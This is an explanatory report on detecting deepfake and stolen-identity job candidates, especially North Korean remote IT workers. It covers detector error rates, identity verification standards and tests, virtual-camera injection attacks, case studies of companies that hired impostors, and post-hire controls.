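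Another independent test, Deepfake-Eval-2024, used deepfakes that people had shared online in 2024. According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), no commercial system reached 90% accuracy on it. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025) reports 82% for the leading commercial detector and 61% to 69% for three open-source models. It also reports that one of the simple open methods reached 81% after more careful tuning. A paid product may therefore have only a small advantage over free software tuned by experts, but few HR departments have such experts.

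Voice detectors have much better results. The one in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* was right 94.5% of the time in 2026, only slightly less often than in 2021. In *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a vendor reports that it ranked first on a leaderboard run by another company, Podonos. Its two models each made three errors in 4,524 files, an accuracy of 99.93%, with a false positive rate of 0.1%. This is stronger evidence than an advertisement, because Podonos ran the test and compared 28 systems. However, the files were recordings, and the result may not hold on a call with a poor connection. A voice check would also miss a candidate who changes only their face.

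Employers can best judge a detector for hiring by the share of deepfakes it catches and the share of honest people it flags, both measured on live calls. Accuracy alone is not enough, because a program that never flagged anyone would be right about more than 99.9% of candidates if only 1 in 1,370 used a deepfake.

### How many flags are right

Suppose a detector catches 95% of deepfakes and wrongly flags 1% of honest candidates. These assumed rates are better than most of the independent video results. Suppose also that the company interviews 100,000 people and that 1 in 1,370 uses a deepfake, the rate Pindrop's figures imply for its own applicants.

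Out of 100,000 candidates, about 73 would be deepfakes, and the detector would flag 69 of them. It would also flag about 1,000 of the 99,927 candidates who aren't deepfakes. Only about 6% of the 1,069 flagged candidates would be deepfakes.

The general formula, which *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) also sets out, is

share of flags that are right = *p* × *d* / (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

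where *p* is the base rate, *d* is the share of deepfakes that the detector catches and *f* is the false positive rate. The base rate in interviews is very uncertain, and it makes a great difference.

| Base rate | Deepfakes flagged | Honest candidates flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,500 | 38 | 1,000 | 4% |
| 1 in 1,370 | 69 | 1,000 | 6% |
| 1 in 100 | 950 | 990 | 49% |
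| 1 in 50 | 1,900 | 980 | 66% |

Even if 1 in 50 candidates is fake, which is near the top of the plausible range for remote technical jobs, a third of the people flagged are honest.

If 1 in 1,370 candidates is a deepfake, a flag still raises the chance that a particular candidate is one to about 1 in 15. That is enough to justify another look, but an employer that rejected everyone with a flag would turn away more than 14 honest people for each deepfake it stopped.

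Even if the detector caught every deepfake, the share of correct flags would rise only from 6.5% to 6.8%. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 41%. An employer comparing products should therefore look first at the false positive rate, and ask how many honest people the vendor tested to get it, because a test on 200 people can't establish a rate of 0.1%.

The same arithmetic shows why interviewers shouldn't rely on their eyes alone. If they spotted deepfakes as well as Pehlivanoglu and colleagues' participants did, they would suspect about 36 of the 73 deepfakes, along with about 25,000 honest candidates. If the rates Firc and colleagues' complete system achieved in 108 sessions held for everyone, it would catch about 71 of the deepfakes and reject about 11,000 honest candidates.

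An employer can make a detector's flags more reliable by using it only on candidates whom interviewers already suspect. If 1 in 100 of those candidates is a deepfake, about half the flags will be right. This helps only if the interviewers' suspicion rests on evidence the detector doesn't use, such as an inconsistent work history. If a bad connection makes a candidate look odd to both the interviewer and the software, the software's flag adds very little.

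### What a flag should lead to

The interviewer can first ask the candidate to switch off virtual backgrounds and beauty filters, improve the lighting and call again from another device. This may clear up a false alarm, and it gives an honest candidate a chance to fix the problem without being accused. If the flag remains, the interviewer should pass the case to colleagues in security, as Halbert did and Rawlins recommends.

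Deel's Neev Wilf and Greenhouse's chief executive, Daniel Chait, both told The Irish Times that their systems only flag information for human review. That is better than automatic rejection, but how much it helps depends on what the reviewer does. Someone who just watches the recording again is no more accurate than an unaided viewer, and now expects to see a fake. The reviewer needs evidence from outside the video, such as an identity check or an in-person meeting.

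Suppose everyone the detector flags goes through a second, unrelated check, which catches 90% of deepfakes and wrongly fails 1% of honest people. It would catch about 62 of the 69 deepfakes and fail about 10 of the 1,000 honest candidates. The share of flagged candidates who are deepfakes would rise from 6% to 86%. A second deepfake detector wouldn't achieve this if it had been trained on similar data, because it would tend to make the same mistakes.

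After its second fake candidate, Vidoc moved the final interview to its office, and Moczadło now pays for candidates to spend at least a full day there before he hires them. He admits that not every company can afford this, but it costs much less if the employer invites only finalists.

Candidates the detector doesn't flag also need an identity check. In the example, the detector misses only about four of the 73 deepfakes, but it also passes every stand-in and every worker who shows his own face under a stolen name.

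## Checking identity, location and devices before hiring

Many employers rely on a background check to confirm who a candidate is. Nisos' *The 2026 DBIR Has a Section Every Company Should Read* (2026) explains that this fails because a standard check establishes that an identity is real, not that it belongs to the person presenting it. Nisos sells more thorough vetting, but KnowBe4's experience supports the point. An impostor who applied as Michael Brown, the American whose name someone used at nine or more companies, would have supplied a real man's details and history.

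The missing step is easy to see in NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), also known as SP 800-63-4. NIST, the American government's standards institute, wrote them for services that check people's identities before giving them online accounts. Private employers don't have to follow them, but they are a useful yardstick. They divide the work into three steps:

1. Resolution: collect enough details to single out one person.
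2. Validation: confirm that the documents are genuine and the details match reliable records.
3. Verification: confirm that the applicant is the person to whom the documents and details belong.

A background check does much of the first two steps and none of the third. NIST also forbids services to verify people by asking what they know, such as an old address or the size of a loan. A candidate who has bought someone's records can answer such questions as well as that person can, and knowing a Social Security number doesn't prove identity either.

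One cheap safeguard is to notify the person whose identity the candidate gives. NIST requires services to send a notice after each identity check, with instructions for anyone who didn't take part. An employer could do the same, using contact details from independent records instead of the application. Michael Brown, whose name someone used at at least nine companies, might then have heard about it from the first. A notice wouldn't help if the real person had lent out their identity, or if the records were out of date.

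### Checking the document

Online identity verification usually starts with a picture of a driving licence or passport. The software should take this picture itself and check that a physical document is in front of the camera. Otherwise, a candidate could upload a stolen picture of a genuine document, which contains no forgery to detect. Many such pictures are available. Computer Crime Research Center's *Joint Advisory Ties North Korean 'WaterPlum' Group to 30,000 Infected Devices* reports that WaterPlum, a North Korean group that poses as recruiters, infected at least 30,000 devices between December 2025 and July 2026.

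The software then looks for signs of forgery, such as a wrong layout or a missing security feature, and compares the printed details with those in the barcode. The service can also compare the printed details with the issuer's records. The altered licences that the Nisos cell used could have passed both comparisons, because the cell kept the real person's details and changed the photograph, and the barcode on an American licence holds text but no picture.

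A digital signature makes this kind of alteration much harder. The chip in a modern passport holds the owner's photograph, digitally signed by the country that issued it, and any change to the photograph makes the signature invalid. NIST reserves its strongest category of evidence for documents protected this way. But many candidates don't have a passport, and the check only works if the service reads the chip rather than just photographing the page.

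NIST allows software that inspects pictures of documents to accept up to 10% of forgeries and reject up to 10% of genuine documents. These limits are loose, but many products still do badly. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested seven in its Remote Identity Validation Rally, using identity documents from Maryland and California and forgeries from a government laboratory. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that five products accepted too many forgeries and four rejected too many genuine documents. One product rejected more than 97% of the genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of the forgeries.

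Only one product met the department's minimum standards on every measure. Microblink says the product was its own and that it accepted 0.88% of forgeries and rejected 3.15% of genuine documents. The products differ so much that an employer learns very little about a vendor from its claim to verify identity documents.

Forgers have already beaten some checks in practice. Shahbuddin and Halbert cite GitLab's account of North Korean workers who forged passports with an online service called VerifTools and removed its watermarks with an automated Photoshop routine. The workers used the passports to get extra verification on professional networking sites. Pindrop saw the same thing in at least two cases where other evidence also pointed to North Korea. A verification badge on a candidate's profile is therefore no substitute for an employer's own check.

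### Matching the face and checking that it is live

Next, the candidate takes a selfie. Software converts the faces in the selfie and on the document into sets of numbers and measures how similar they are. NIST allows the software to match at most 1 in 10,000 pairs of images of different people, and to reject at most 1 in 100 pairs of the same person.

DHS tested 16 face-matching products with 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten met all of the minimum standards, but three failed to match more than half of the pairs of photos showing the same person. The typical product was 11 times more likely to accept an impostor who was demographically similar to the document's owner, and only seven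 products kept this error acceptably low. Similar impostors are the more realistic test for hiring, since a fraudster can choose whose identity to steal.

The better face-matching products are still hard to fool. Shufti, a vendor, says its product accepted lookalike impostors in 50 of 250,000 attempts, or 1 in 5,000. By comparison, Microblink's product accepted about 1 in 114 forged documents. An impostor would therefore do better to put his own face on the document, as the Nisos cell did, than to rely on looking like its owner. Face matching can't make up for a weak document check, because the two faces would match.

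The liveness check should catch someone who holds up a photograph of the document's owner. Active checks ask the person to do something, such as turn their head, while passive checks only analyse the picture or video. NIST requires that fewer than 7% of impostors get through.

DHS tested six active and 12 passive liveness detection products. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that three active products stopped enough attacks to meet DHS's minimum standard, but only one passive product did. The passive product, made by Paravision, accepted 1.7% of attacks, rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest users and took 2.3 seconds. Idemia's active product accepted 3.3%, rejected 4.8% of honest users and took 23 seconds. Another active product stopped every attack but rejected about 6% of honest users.

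These results concern attempts to pass off a fake face as a live one. An impostor who shows his own face beside a forged licence would probably pass a liveness check, because his face is live.

### Video that bypasses the camera

The DHS liveness test covered presentation attacks, in which someone shows a real camera a fake, such as a printed photograph, a mask or a screen. An injection attack, such as a live face swap sent through a virtual camera, bypasses the real camera, so there are no paper edges or screen reflections to find.

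Active checks can fail against a live face swap because it copies the attacker's movements, including head turns made on request. Firc and colleagues cite earlier studies in which injected video defeated commercial liveness services. They also note that ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing resistance to presentation attacks, doesn't cover virtual cameras. A vendor can therefore meet the standard without showing that its product stops a live face swap.

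A presentation published by NIST gives examples of ways to look for both the injection and the fake itself. To find an injection, a service can check for tampering with the camera, software that imitates a phone, or unusual technical data from the session. To find the fake, it can look for traces of AI or make an unpredictable request.

*Virtual camera detection* (Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov et al., 2025) describes how to look for a virtual camera without examining the picture. The web page requests a series of picture sizes and frame rates from the camera, including unrealistic ones such as a height of 11 or 10,001 pixels. It records the settings the camera reports, the settings it actually delivers and how long it takes to respond. A physical camera usually needs time to reconfigure its hardware. In one example, a real camera took more than 50 times as long as a virtual one to respond to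 four of the six requests. The virtual camera also stopped changing its picture size partway through.

Real cameras vary too, so Kurmankhojayev and colleagues trained a model on 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attacks. The model's mistakes depended on how strict they made it.

| Virtual cameras missed | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 1% | 68.3% |
| 0.1% | 91.7% |

Kurmankhojayev and colleagues, who work for the identity verification company Verigram, describe the model's false positive rate as low, which seems inconsistent with these figures. They say that more training data noticeably improved the results but do not give the new rates. About 90% of the genuine sessions came from phones and tablets, so the model may perform differently on the laptops that many candidates use for interviews.

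Checking the camera's name would be simpler, but the name identified the attacker's virtual camera program in only about a quarter of the attack sessions. In the rest, the name was missing or harmless, such as "front". Since honest people also use virtual cameras, the service can ask anyone it flags to repeat the check with their phone's built-in camera.

NIST requires remote identity services to look for virtual cameras and phone emulators and to analyse the video for signs of manipulation. Staff who conduct the check by video must also make random requests, such as asking the person to move an object between the camera and their face. That request may already be becoming less useful, because covering the face made one of the programs that Firc and colleagues tested harder to detect. NIST acknowledges that its measures can't stop every attack.

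A camera could also sign its own video, which would show that nothing had replaced the video on the way. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reports that experts consider this technically possible but don't expect it to be required soon, partly because many consumer cameras lack such protection.

### Standards for stopping injected video

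The French and German cybersecurity agencies, ANSSI and BSI, say that video identity verification systems must detect both presentation and injection attacks. CEN/TS 18099 is a European specification for testing how well systems detect injection attacks. Its Swedish edition, SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), covers how to plan such a test and includes trials with genuine users, so a product can't do well just by rejecting everyone.

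The international equivalent, ISO's *Biometric data injection attack detection*, is still a working draft, and the testing laboratory iBeta expects the final standard in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026). ISO's *Biometric deepfake attack detection*, a standard for testing deepfake detection in identity systems, is at an even earlier stage.

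A separate European standard, ETSI 119 461, already requires some European companies to run documented tests for injection attacks. Biometric Update's *IAD testing set to take off as QTSP deadline passes* says that qualified trust service providers, which supply services such as legally recognised electronic signatures, had until 21 May 2026 to meet the EU's updated identity rules. These requirements apply to identity services rather than ordinary employers, but an employer can ask a vendor for its CEN/TS 18099 results, including the share of genuine users the product rejected.

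### Clues in the application

An employer can look for technical clues before asking candidates for documents. A hiring system can record the internet address an application came from, look up the phone number and email address, and create a device fingerprint, a combination of hardware and software details that helps it recognise the same machine again. NIST recommends several of these checks to identity services, but every clue has innocent explanations.

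| Clue | Why it may matter | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Internet address in an unexpected country | The candidate may be lying about where they live | They are travelling, or their network sends traffic through another country |
| VPN, a service that hides a user's location | It may conceal a worker abroad | They value their privacy or are on public Wi-Fi |
| Same device fingerprint as another applicant | One person may be running several identities | They share a computer at home or in a library, or own the same model |
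| Internet-based phone number | People can get one without a local SIM card | They don't want recruiters to have their personal number |
| Number recently moved to another phone | Someone may have taken over the real owner's number | They have just changed phone or network |
| New email or LinkedIn account | The identity may be new too | They opened it for their job search |
| Virtual mailbox as a postal address | The candidate may not live there | They move often or need to keep their home address private |
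| Same résumé text or phone number as another applicant | The applications may come from one group | They used the same template or recruitment agency |

The value of a clue depends on how much more common it is among fake candidates than among honest ones. Shahbuddin and Halbert found that 29.6% of the confirmed fraudulent applicants who booked interviews at Pindrop used a VPN, but they had not yet measured the share among honest applicants. If that share were 10% and 5% of all applicants were fake, an applicant using a VPN would have about a 13% chance of being fake. If 30% of honest applicants used one, the employer would learn almost nothing from it. Pindrop therefore doesn't treat a VPN as suspicious by itself, though it looks more closely at services and addresses that investigators have linked to attacks.

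A local internet address isn't very reassuring either. In the same group of confirmed fraudulent applicants, 59% had American internet addresses. Some may have been in the United States, and others may have used a VPN or a laptop farm.

The most striking difference that Shahbuddin and Halbert report between the confirmed cases and legitimate applicants is in operating systems. Windows 10 accounted for 59% of the confirmed cases, a 2019 version of macOS for 31% and Linux for 9%. Nobody in those cases used Windows 11 or a recent macOS, while Shahbuddin and Halbert say that modern systems dominate among legitimate applicants. They suggest that fraudsters share old machines or use simulated ones. However, web browsers commonly identify Windows 11 as Windows 10, and newer versions of macOS as the 2019 one. If Pindrop relied on that information, some of the systems it counted as old may have been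 new. Shahbuddin and Halbert don't explain how they identified the systems or give the figures for legitimate applicants.

The evidence on email addresses is weaker still. Of 1,433 résumés that Pindrop considered suspicious, 137 had an address containing "dev", which is an obvious choice for honest developers too.

Links between applicants are more informative, because several matching details are unlikely to be a coincidence. Starting from one confirmed fake, Pindrop found 23 more suspicious applicants dating back to 2023. The links included identical résumés under different names, overlapping phone numbers and reused code repositories. If the first person was honest, however, this method may cast suspicion on everyone connected to them. A small employer may never see two applications from the same group, whereas a hiring platform can compare applications sent to many companies.

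### The eleven-country alert

The joint alert the FBI published on 31 July 2026 lists separate warning signs for online work platforms and for employers. The United States issued it with Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain, according to The Straits Times' *US, allies issue alert to companies over North Korea IT workers*.

Platforms can see how people use their accounts over time. The eleven governments tell them to look for people who often change their name, contact details or bank account, stay logged in for unusually long periods, or record implausibly long hours. Other signs are several accounts sharing an IP address, one account switching rapidly between IP addresses, and fake reviews written by users to improve their own ratings.

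Employers have less information to work with. Warning signs include a candidate who refuses video meetings, doesn't match the photograph on their identity document or offers to work for less than the usual rate. Manipulated video is another sign, but most of the signs would also apply to an impostor who shows his own face.

The governments say only that a combination of these signs makes it possible that an applicant is a North Korean worker. They give no figures for how often each sign appears among North Korean workers or honest applicants. An honest applicant who works at home and then on a train may use several internet addresses, and a new freelancer may charge low rates to win a first client. The signs are reasons to check an applicant's identity, but the alert gives no basis for rejecting someone for any one of them.

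The alert also calls for strict document review and in-person interviews. This advice is for companies that run online platforms, although some coverage of hiring fraud gives employers similar advice. A platform with users all over the world would find it hard to meet them in person. The alert also warns of stand-ins who meet clients face to face, which weakens the case for relying on such meetings.

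### Meeting in person

An in-person interview rules out a deepfake and stops a worker in China or North Korea who has nobody to send in their place. But interviewers who only talk to the candidate still don't know who that person is.

At NIST's highest level of identity checking, a trained staff member meets the applicant, and the service records at least one physical characteristic, such as the face or fingerprints. An employer could adapt this by examining the candidate's documents at the interview and, where the law allows, keeping a photograph. It could then check that the same person appears on the first day and in later video meetings, which would catch a stand-in who attends only the interview.

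Fraudsters can afford to send stand-ins to in-person interviews. Suppose the Nisos cell had paid a stand-in $2,000 per interview and had needed three interviews for every offer. Stand-ins would have cost it $456,000 for the 76 offers, while the jobs would have paid at least $4 million a year combined. But the cell would also have had to find people who could travel to each employer, and every appearance would have given the authorities another witness.

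An in-person technical test would be a bigger obstacle. The accomplices who took drug tests for the cell only had to show up, but a stand-in at an engineering interview has to be an engineer or secretly get answers from one. Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong, who showed his own face and documents but had never developed software, would probably have struggled to write code in front of an interviewer.

In-person interviews work best when they test identity and skill together. A capable engineer could still pass under their own name and then hand the job to someone else, which only checks after hiring can catch.

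### How many employers check, and when

There is little good evidence on how many employers use these checks. Gartner, which sells research rather than identity checks, put the share using software to validate identity documents at 7% in 2024. Nobody without a related product to sell seems to have published a more recent figure.

In a 2025 survey by Software Finder, which helps businesses choose software, 31% of hiring professionals said they used "AI or deepfake detection software", and nearly 40% said their company planned to invest in detection within a year, according to Biometric Update. The 31% may include people using programs that look for AI-written résumés, so the two surveys don't show that screening rose from 7% to 31%. Companies also often don't carry out plans to buy software.

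Identity checks are becoming easier to buy because hiring platforms are adding them to software that recruiters already use. In June 2025, *New Verification Technology Spots Fake AI Employees Attempting to Infiltrate Companies* (Urdiales Antelo, 2025) described a partnership between the hiring platform Greenhouse and CLEAR, a company known for its identity checks at American airports. Their product would combine a document check with facial recognition, and employers would be able to use it before a video interview or before signing a contract. Greenhouse's chief executive, Daniel Chait, has since told The Irish Times that some employers ask for identification at the start of the process and others later, but he didn't say how many do each.

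Checking candidates early saves interviewers from spending hours on fake ones, but it inconveniences far more honest people than checking later. A system that combined the best DHS results for documents, face matching and liveness would wrongly reject nearly 4% of honest candidates on the first attempt, if its errors were independent. Suppose 1,000 honest people apply for a job, the employer interviews 50 and three become finalists. Checking every applicant would wrongly reject nearly 40 people on the first attempt, while checking only interviewees would reject about two and checking only finalists would probably reject none.

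| When the employer checks identity | People checked | Honest people wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| At application | 1,000 | about 37 |
| Before the first interview | 50 | about 2 |
| Before an offer | 3 | about 1 in every 9 vacancies |

Some of these people would pass on a second attempt, but many products perform worse than the best ones. A service that barely met NIST's limits for documents and face matching would reject about 11% before checking for liveness.

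For most jobs, the identity check before an offer is the most important, because it requires documents from only a few people and comes before anyone gets access to company systems. A company that receives many fake applications may also want to check identity before the first interview, so that interviewers can compare the person on screen with a verified photograph. A single early check isn't enough, since a different person could attend later rounds.

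Deel bought Clarity and says it wants to check identity continuously, during hiring and after someone starts work. Neev Wilf, who joined Deel from Clarity, told The Irish Times that security teams usually want every available protection, while recruiters worry about making hiring harder for candidates. That disagreement may slow adoption of the software.

Some companies have returned to in-person interviews to make sure candidates are real, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Biometric Update, but Biometric Update doesn't say how many. In Software Finder's survey, nearly seven in ten respondents said they would support compulsory "live only" interviews, though these could include live video calls.

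Meanwhile, many employers are replacing human interviewers with AI. The share of job seekers who had experienced an AI-led interview doubled from 9% in the third quarter of 2025 to 18% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Gartner surveys that The Irish Times also reports. An employer that automates its first round of interviews may need an identity check at that stage, because no recruiter is watching the candidate.

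## What fake employees do once hired, and how companies limit it

No set of pre-hire checks catches every fake candidate, so employers also have to limit what fake employees can do once hired. Nearly all the public evidence of harm comes from North Korean cases. It is strong on the wages these workers collect and much weaker on spying.

### What they take

Most of the fake employees discovered so far wanted a salary. Fortune reports that in December 2024 the United States indicted 14 North Koreans, accusing them of funnelling at least $88 million from businesses into a weapons programme over six years. According to NBC News' *He was a perfect hire*, Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm in Arizona that helped workers earn more than $17 million from over 300 American organisations. That is an average of roughly $57,000 per organisation, or about three months' pay in the best-paid jobs that the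 Nisos cell pursued. Chapman was sentenced to more than eight years in prison.

Defence Connect's *US, Australia crack down on growing threat of North Korean remote workers* gives the 2024 estimate as $350 million to $800 million, so the often-quoted $800 million a year is the top of the range. A former CIA official told Congress that as much as 90% of a worker's wages goes to the North Korean state.

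Ryan LaSalle, the chief executive of Nisos, estimated that the cell his firm infiltrated earned about $6 million in a year. He was speaking on a podcast from the Australian law firm Allens, *Detecting, mitigating and managing the modern insider threat*. The host gave a similar rate, over $4.5 million in ten months. Both figures are near the low end of what the cell's 76 job offers could have paid, so the cell probably lost many of the jobs quickly.

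Employers usually get some work in return for these wages, and Verizon's researchers heard that a few of the impostors were top performers. When these workers steal data, the employer gets nothing in return. The Justice Department says one North Korean worker stole sensitive information about American military technology, but NBC News does not report its value. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* says these workers have started to seek jobs in human resources and marketing, which could give them access to personnel or customer records instead of code.

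Fake employees can also use copied data for extortion. NBC News reported that at least three organisations suffered hundreds of thousands of dollars in damage when workers extorted them and published proprietary information. Prosecutors allege that some of the 14 North Koreans indicted in 2024 made similar threats. Critical Start's *The Threat of North Korean IT Workers* says the FBI's complaint centre updated its guidance in January 2025 after workers who had been found out demanded ransoms for stolen code and data. Locking a worker's account at that point does not protect anything he has already copied.

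The clearest case of stolen cryptocurrency is in Atlanta, where prosecutors accuse Kim Kwang Jin of taking about $740,000 from his employer. North Korean hackers have stolen far more, including $1.5 billion in a single theft in 2025, but NBC News treats those thefts as separate from the IT worker scheme.

The claim that fake employees pass their access to state hackers has the weakest evidence. Some security companies suggest that they do, but Verizon's team did not have enough data to substantiate it. Insurance Journal's *US Sanctions Target North Korean Fake-Tech-Worker Scheme* (2025) cites a Treasury statement that some workers had put malware on company networks. *Sanctioning Malicious North Korean Cyber Actors* (Bruce, 2025) announced American sanctions on Song Kum Hyok, who took part in an IT worker scheme and had links to the North Korean hacking group Andariel. This overlap makes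 it plausible that workers give hackers access to their employers' networks, but it doesn't show that any worker has done so.

### How two companies found out

KnowBe4 hired its fake employee in 2024 as a principal software engineer for an internal AI team. He had passed every pre-hire check, although Sjouwerman later noticed inconsistent names in the background check. Sjouwerman also warned other employers not to rely on email references alone.

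The company then sent the man a Mac laptop. At 9.55pm on 15 July, its security software raised the first of several alerts about his account. He had used a Raspberry Pi, a computer about the size of a bank card, to download malware. He had also altered session history files and transferred suspicious files. When the security team asked what was going on, he said he had been following a router guide to fix a slow connection. The team tried to get him on a call, but he said he was unavailable and then stopped replying. About 25 minutes after the first alert, the team isolated the laptop.

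KnowBe4 (2024) says its security tools blocked the fake employee's malware before it ran. The malware was designed to steal data saved in web browsers. The company guesses that he hoped to find data left by a previous user, but the laptop was new. As a new employee, he could use email, Slack and Zoom but had no access to customer data, code or KnowBe4's own product, and he opened only his inbox.

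The interviews failed because the altered photograph matched the man on the screen, and the background check failed because the identity belonged to a real American. The security software caught him, and his limited access left him little to steal. But he was easy to detect because he loaded malware as soon as the laptop arrived. A worker who only wanted the salary would have done much less that the software could detect.

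Spokeo caught a new hire because people remembered the interviewed candidate's face and noticed that the moustache was missing. Harrison Tang, the chief operating officer, told IT Brew that the man he interviewed "looked like Mario". The candidate had seemed so well suited to the job that Tang told his team he hoped it wasn't too good to be true.

Someone may simply have shaved between the interview and the first day, and IT Brew says the mismatch was only part of the reason for the dismissal. Spokeo's hiring process had let a different man start the job than the one who was offered it. The company now verifies candidates' identities after the recruiter's first screening, but this would stop a similar swap only if someone also checked that the verified person was the one who started work.

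### Hiring suspects on purpose

A few investigators have hired suspected North Korean workers to see what they do. Nisos did this with the applicant from Florida whose résumé had mirrored its job advertisement, whom LaSalle calls "Joe" (NBC News spells it "Jo"). In his second interview, the head of HR, Magen Gicinto, asked how his house had fared in a hurricane she had made up, and he said it was fine. Nisos' *From Red Flags to Laptop Farms* describes the question as a trap to test whether he was reading answers from AI. Minutes later she asked him to share his screen, and he left the call.

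About two weeks later, Gicinto offered him a $5,000 retainer for urgent AI work, and he accepted at once. He gave a delivery address that had no connection to the real man whose identity he was using. Nisos alerted the FBI and then sent a laptop that recorded his screen, keystrokes and the view from its camera. The camera showed what seemed to be a closet full of equipment. About 40 devices were on the network, and around 20 of them were part of a laptop farm.

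Joe used the laptop for his own email and then logged in to his team's collaboration server. He had saved his passwords in his Google account, so Nisos could follow the whole cell. Joe held three other jobs and sometimes applied for 50 more in a day. The team's captains docked workers $1 for each mistake in an application, and LaSalle says they also penalised people for applying to jobs that required them to come into an office. Workers who lost a job posted a sad picture, and the team moved on.

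When LaSalle telephoned the other companies where members of the cell worked, most didn't know they had hired fake employees, even those with strong security teams. The workers were doing their jobs from company laptops on American internet connections, so ordinary monitoring had little to detect.

Nisos kept Joe busy with onboarding and training and made excuses for not giving him any work. It ended the arrangement in September 2025, before it had to pay him, and he sent the laptop back from a different house. Most employers shouldn't try this. Nisos had former intelligence officers on staff and was in contact with law enforcement, partly to avoid paying someone under sanctions.

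The security researchers Mauro Eldritch and Heiner García have carried out two similar investigations. *Smile, You're on Camera*, published in December 2025, describes the first. The researchers set up a fake laptop farm, and García posed as an American developer willing to lend his identity. A recruiter known as Blaze offered him 20% of the salary if he attended the interviews himself, or 10% if he provided only his details and a laptop. The "laptops" were virtual machines from the security company ANY.RUN, which recorded everything Blaze did.

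Blaze connected through the common remote-control program AnyDesk, inspected the hardware and searched the web for "where is my location". Later he installed Google's remote desktop tool and protected it with the PIN 123456. He also turned on browser synchronisation, which revealed the AI tools he used to fill in applications and answer interview questions. The researchers repeatedly crashed the machines and left him stuck in CAPTCHA tests, so he never started a job. This protected potential victims, but it means the investigation can't show what he would have done with an employer's data.

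For the second investigation, described in *Smile, You're on Camera. Part 2* (August 2026), Eldritch and García invented a cryptocurrency company called Ballena Azul and hired three developers. The first came through a suspected North Korean recruiter. He recommended the second, who recommended the third.

An employer that asked for documents and read them carefully would have had reason to reject three of the four applicants. The first man said he lived in Texas but sent a Californian driving licence, and data in the image file showed that it had been processed with Google's Gemini. The third sent a licence in another person's name. Blaze wouldn't provide photo identification until after his first month's pay, and he didn't get the job.

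The new employees first checked their machines' hardware and apparent location, as Blaze had done. They asked ChatGPT about basic parts of their work and struggled to obtain the free test currency they needed. At one daily meeting, the second man seemed to fake a coughing fit when it was his turn to speak, probably because his translation software had failed.

The three men may have been weak developers, but the researchers also disrupted their work by cutting their internet connections and making their mouse pointers disappear. The write-up doesn't report any theft, but the company was fictitious and had little to steal. The men left after an accomplice of the researchers posed as a co-founder and questioned them about their identities.

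### Controls after the offer

The simplest control is to compare the new employee with a picture of the interviewee, since LaSalle says the person who starts work is often not the one the company hired. This check would not have caught KnowBe4's fake employee, who appeared in all the interviews himself. It also fails when an American accomplice attends both the interviews and the meetings while someone abroad does the work, which was one of the Nisos cell's arrangements.

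Employers can also control where the laptop goes. According to LaSalle, fake employees often ask for a new delivery address at the last moment and give a sympathetic reason, such as a visit to a sick mother. Some of these requests are legitimate, so the employer should verify the new address before sending anything. KnowBe4 now sends laptops for new American employees to a nearby UPS shop, where the employees must show photo identification to collect them. The shop can't check whether the customer is the person the company interviewed, so an accomplice with a well-forged licence might still collect the laptop, but he would have to appear in person each time.

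Once the laptop is running, security software can look for remote-control programs such as AnyDesk and block them. It is much less likely to detect a KVM switch, the remote-control hardware in the farm where Joe's laptop went. According to Nisos, the type used there works even before the laptop's operating system starts. DomainTools' *From Laptops to Laundromats* says Kejia Wang also used KVM switches.

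Asking a new hire to join a video call using only the company laptop's built-in camera may be a better test. In Joe's case, that camera showed a closet because he was somewhere else. An accomplice could still sit in front of the camera, or the worker could claim it was broken. LaSalle lists repeated camera trouble as a warning sign, although the problem may be real.

Limiting new employees' access in the first weeks protects data, as it did at KnowBe4, but the company still pays any impostor it has hired. AARP quotes a warning that new employees typically spend their first 30 to 60 days in orientation and training, which an impostor can fake while drawing a salary, perhaps from several companies at once. Finishing the training doesn't prove that an employee is genuine, since fake employees, as LaSalle describes them, are unusually punctual with compulsory courses.

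Early limits also don't stop a thief who waits. In the Atlanta case, prosecutors say the theft came about 15 months after Kim joined. Requiring a second person to approve any change to code that controls money would have made it harder. Eldritch and García point out that several operatives in one company could approve each other's changes. This is a realistic concern, since prosecutors say a member of Kim's group got a colleague hired at the Serbian company. The approver should therefore have no connection to the person who made the change.

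Repeating identity checks can catch a swap made months after the first day. Few employees currently face such checks. In HYPR's survey, 65% of organisations used identity verification tools, but the tools covered only 28% of employees on average. Tang recommends combining at least two kinds of evidence: something the employee knows, a face or fingerprint, possession of a particular device, or location. Passwords and one-time codes are weak protection against a team, because its members can share them, as the developers at Ballena Azul did through a website. A face is harder to share, but an accomplice who is officially the employee will pass every face check.

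LaSalle suggests that a control should cost less than a flight, because an employer can always fly someone in and meet them. That is a sensible limit for a well-paid remote job. A company could bring each new employee to an office in the first week, check their documents and have them work beside a colleague for a day. This would expose most impostors who depend on a team abroad, but not an employee who shows up as himself and later gives the work to someone else.

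The last control is to watch for unusual behaviour. LaSalle's warning signs include a change of bank details just before the first day or just after the first payslip, missed meetings, and work that gets worse as the person takes on more jobs. An employee who can't explain work he has just delivered may not have done it himself. Odd working hours can also be a warning sign. Joe usually started between 1am and 5am Florida time, worked for up to ten hours and took only Saturdays off.

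All of these signs have innocent explanations, and monitoring data can mislead people who don't know the work. LaSalle gives the example of a hospital that tracked its staff through their badges. The data showed five nurses moving constantly between rooms while a sixth took an hour for lunch, and HR wanted to fire her. She had gone out to buy lunch for the other five so they could keep working. A manager who knows the team should look at the evidence before anyone accuses an employee. The law may also restrict what data the company can collect.

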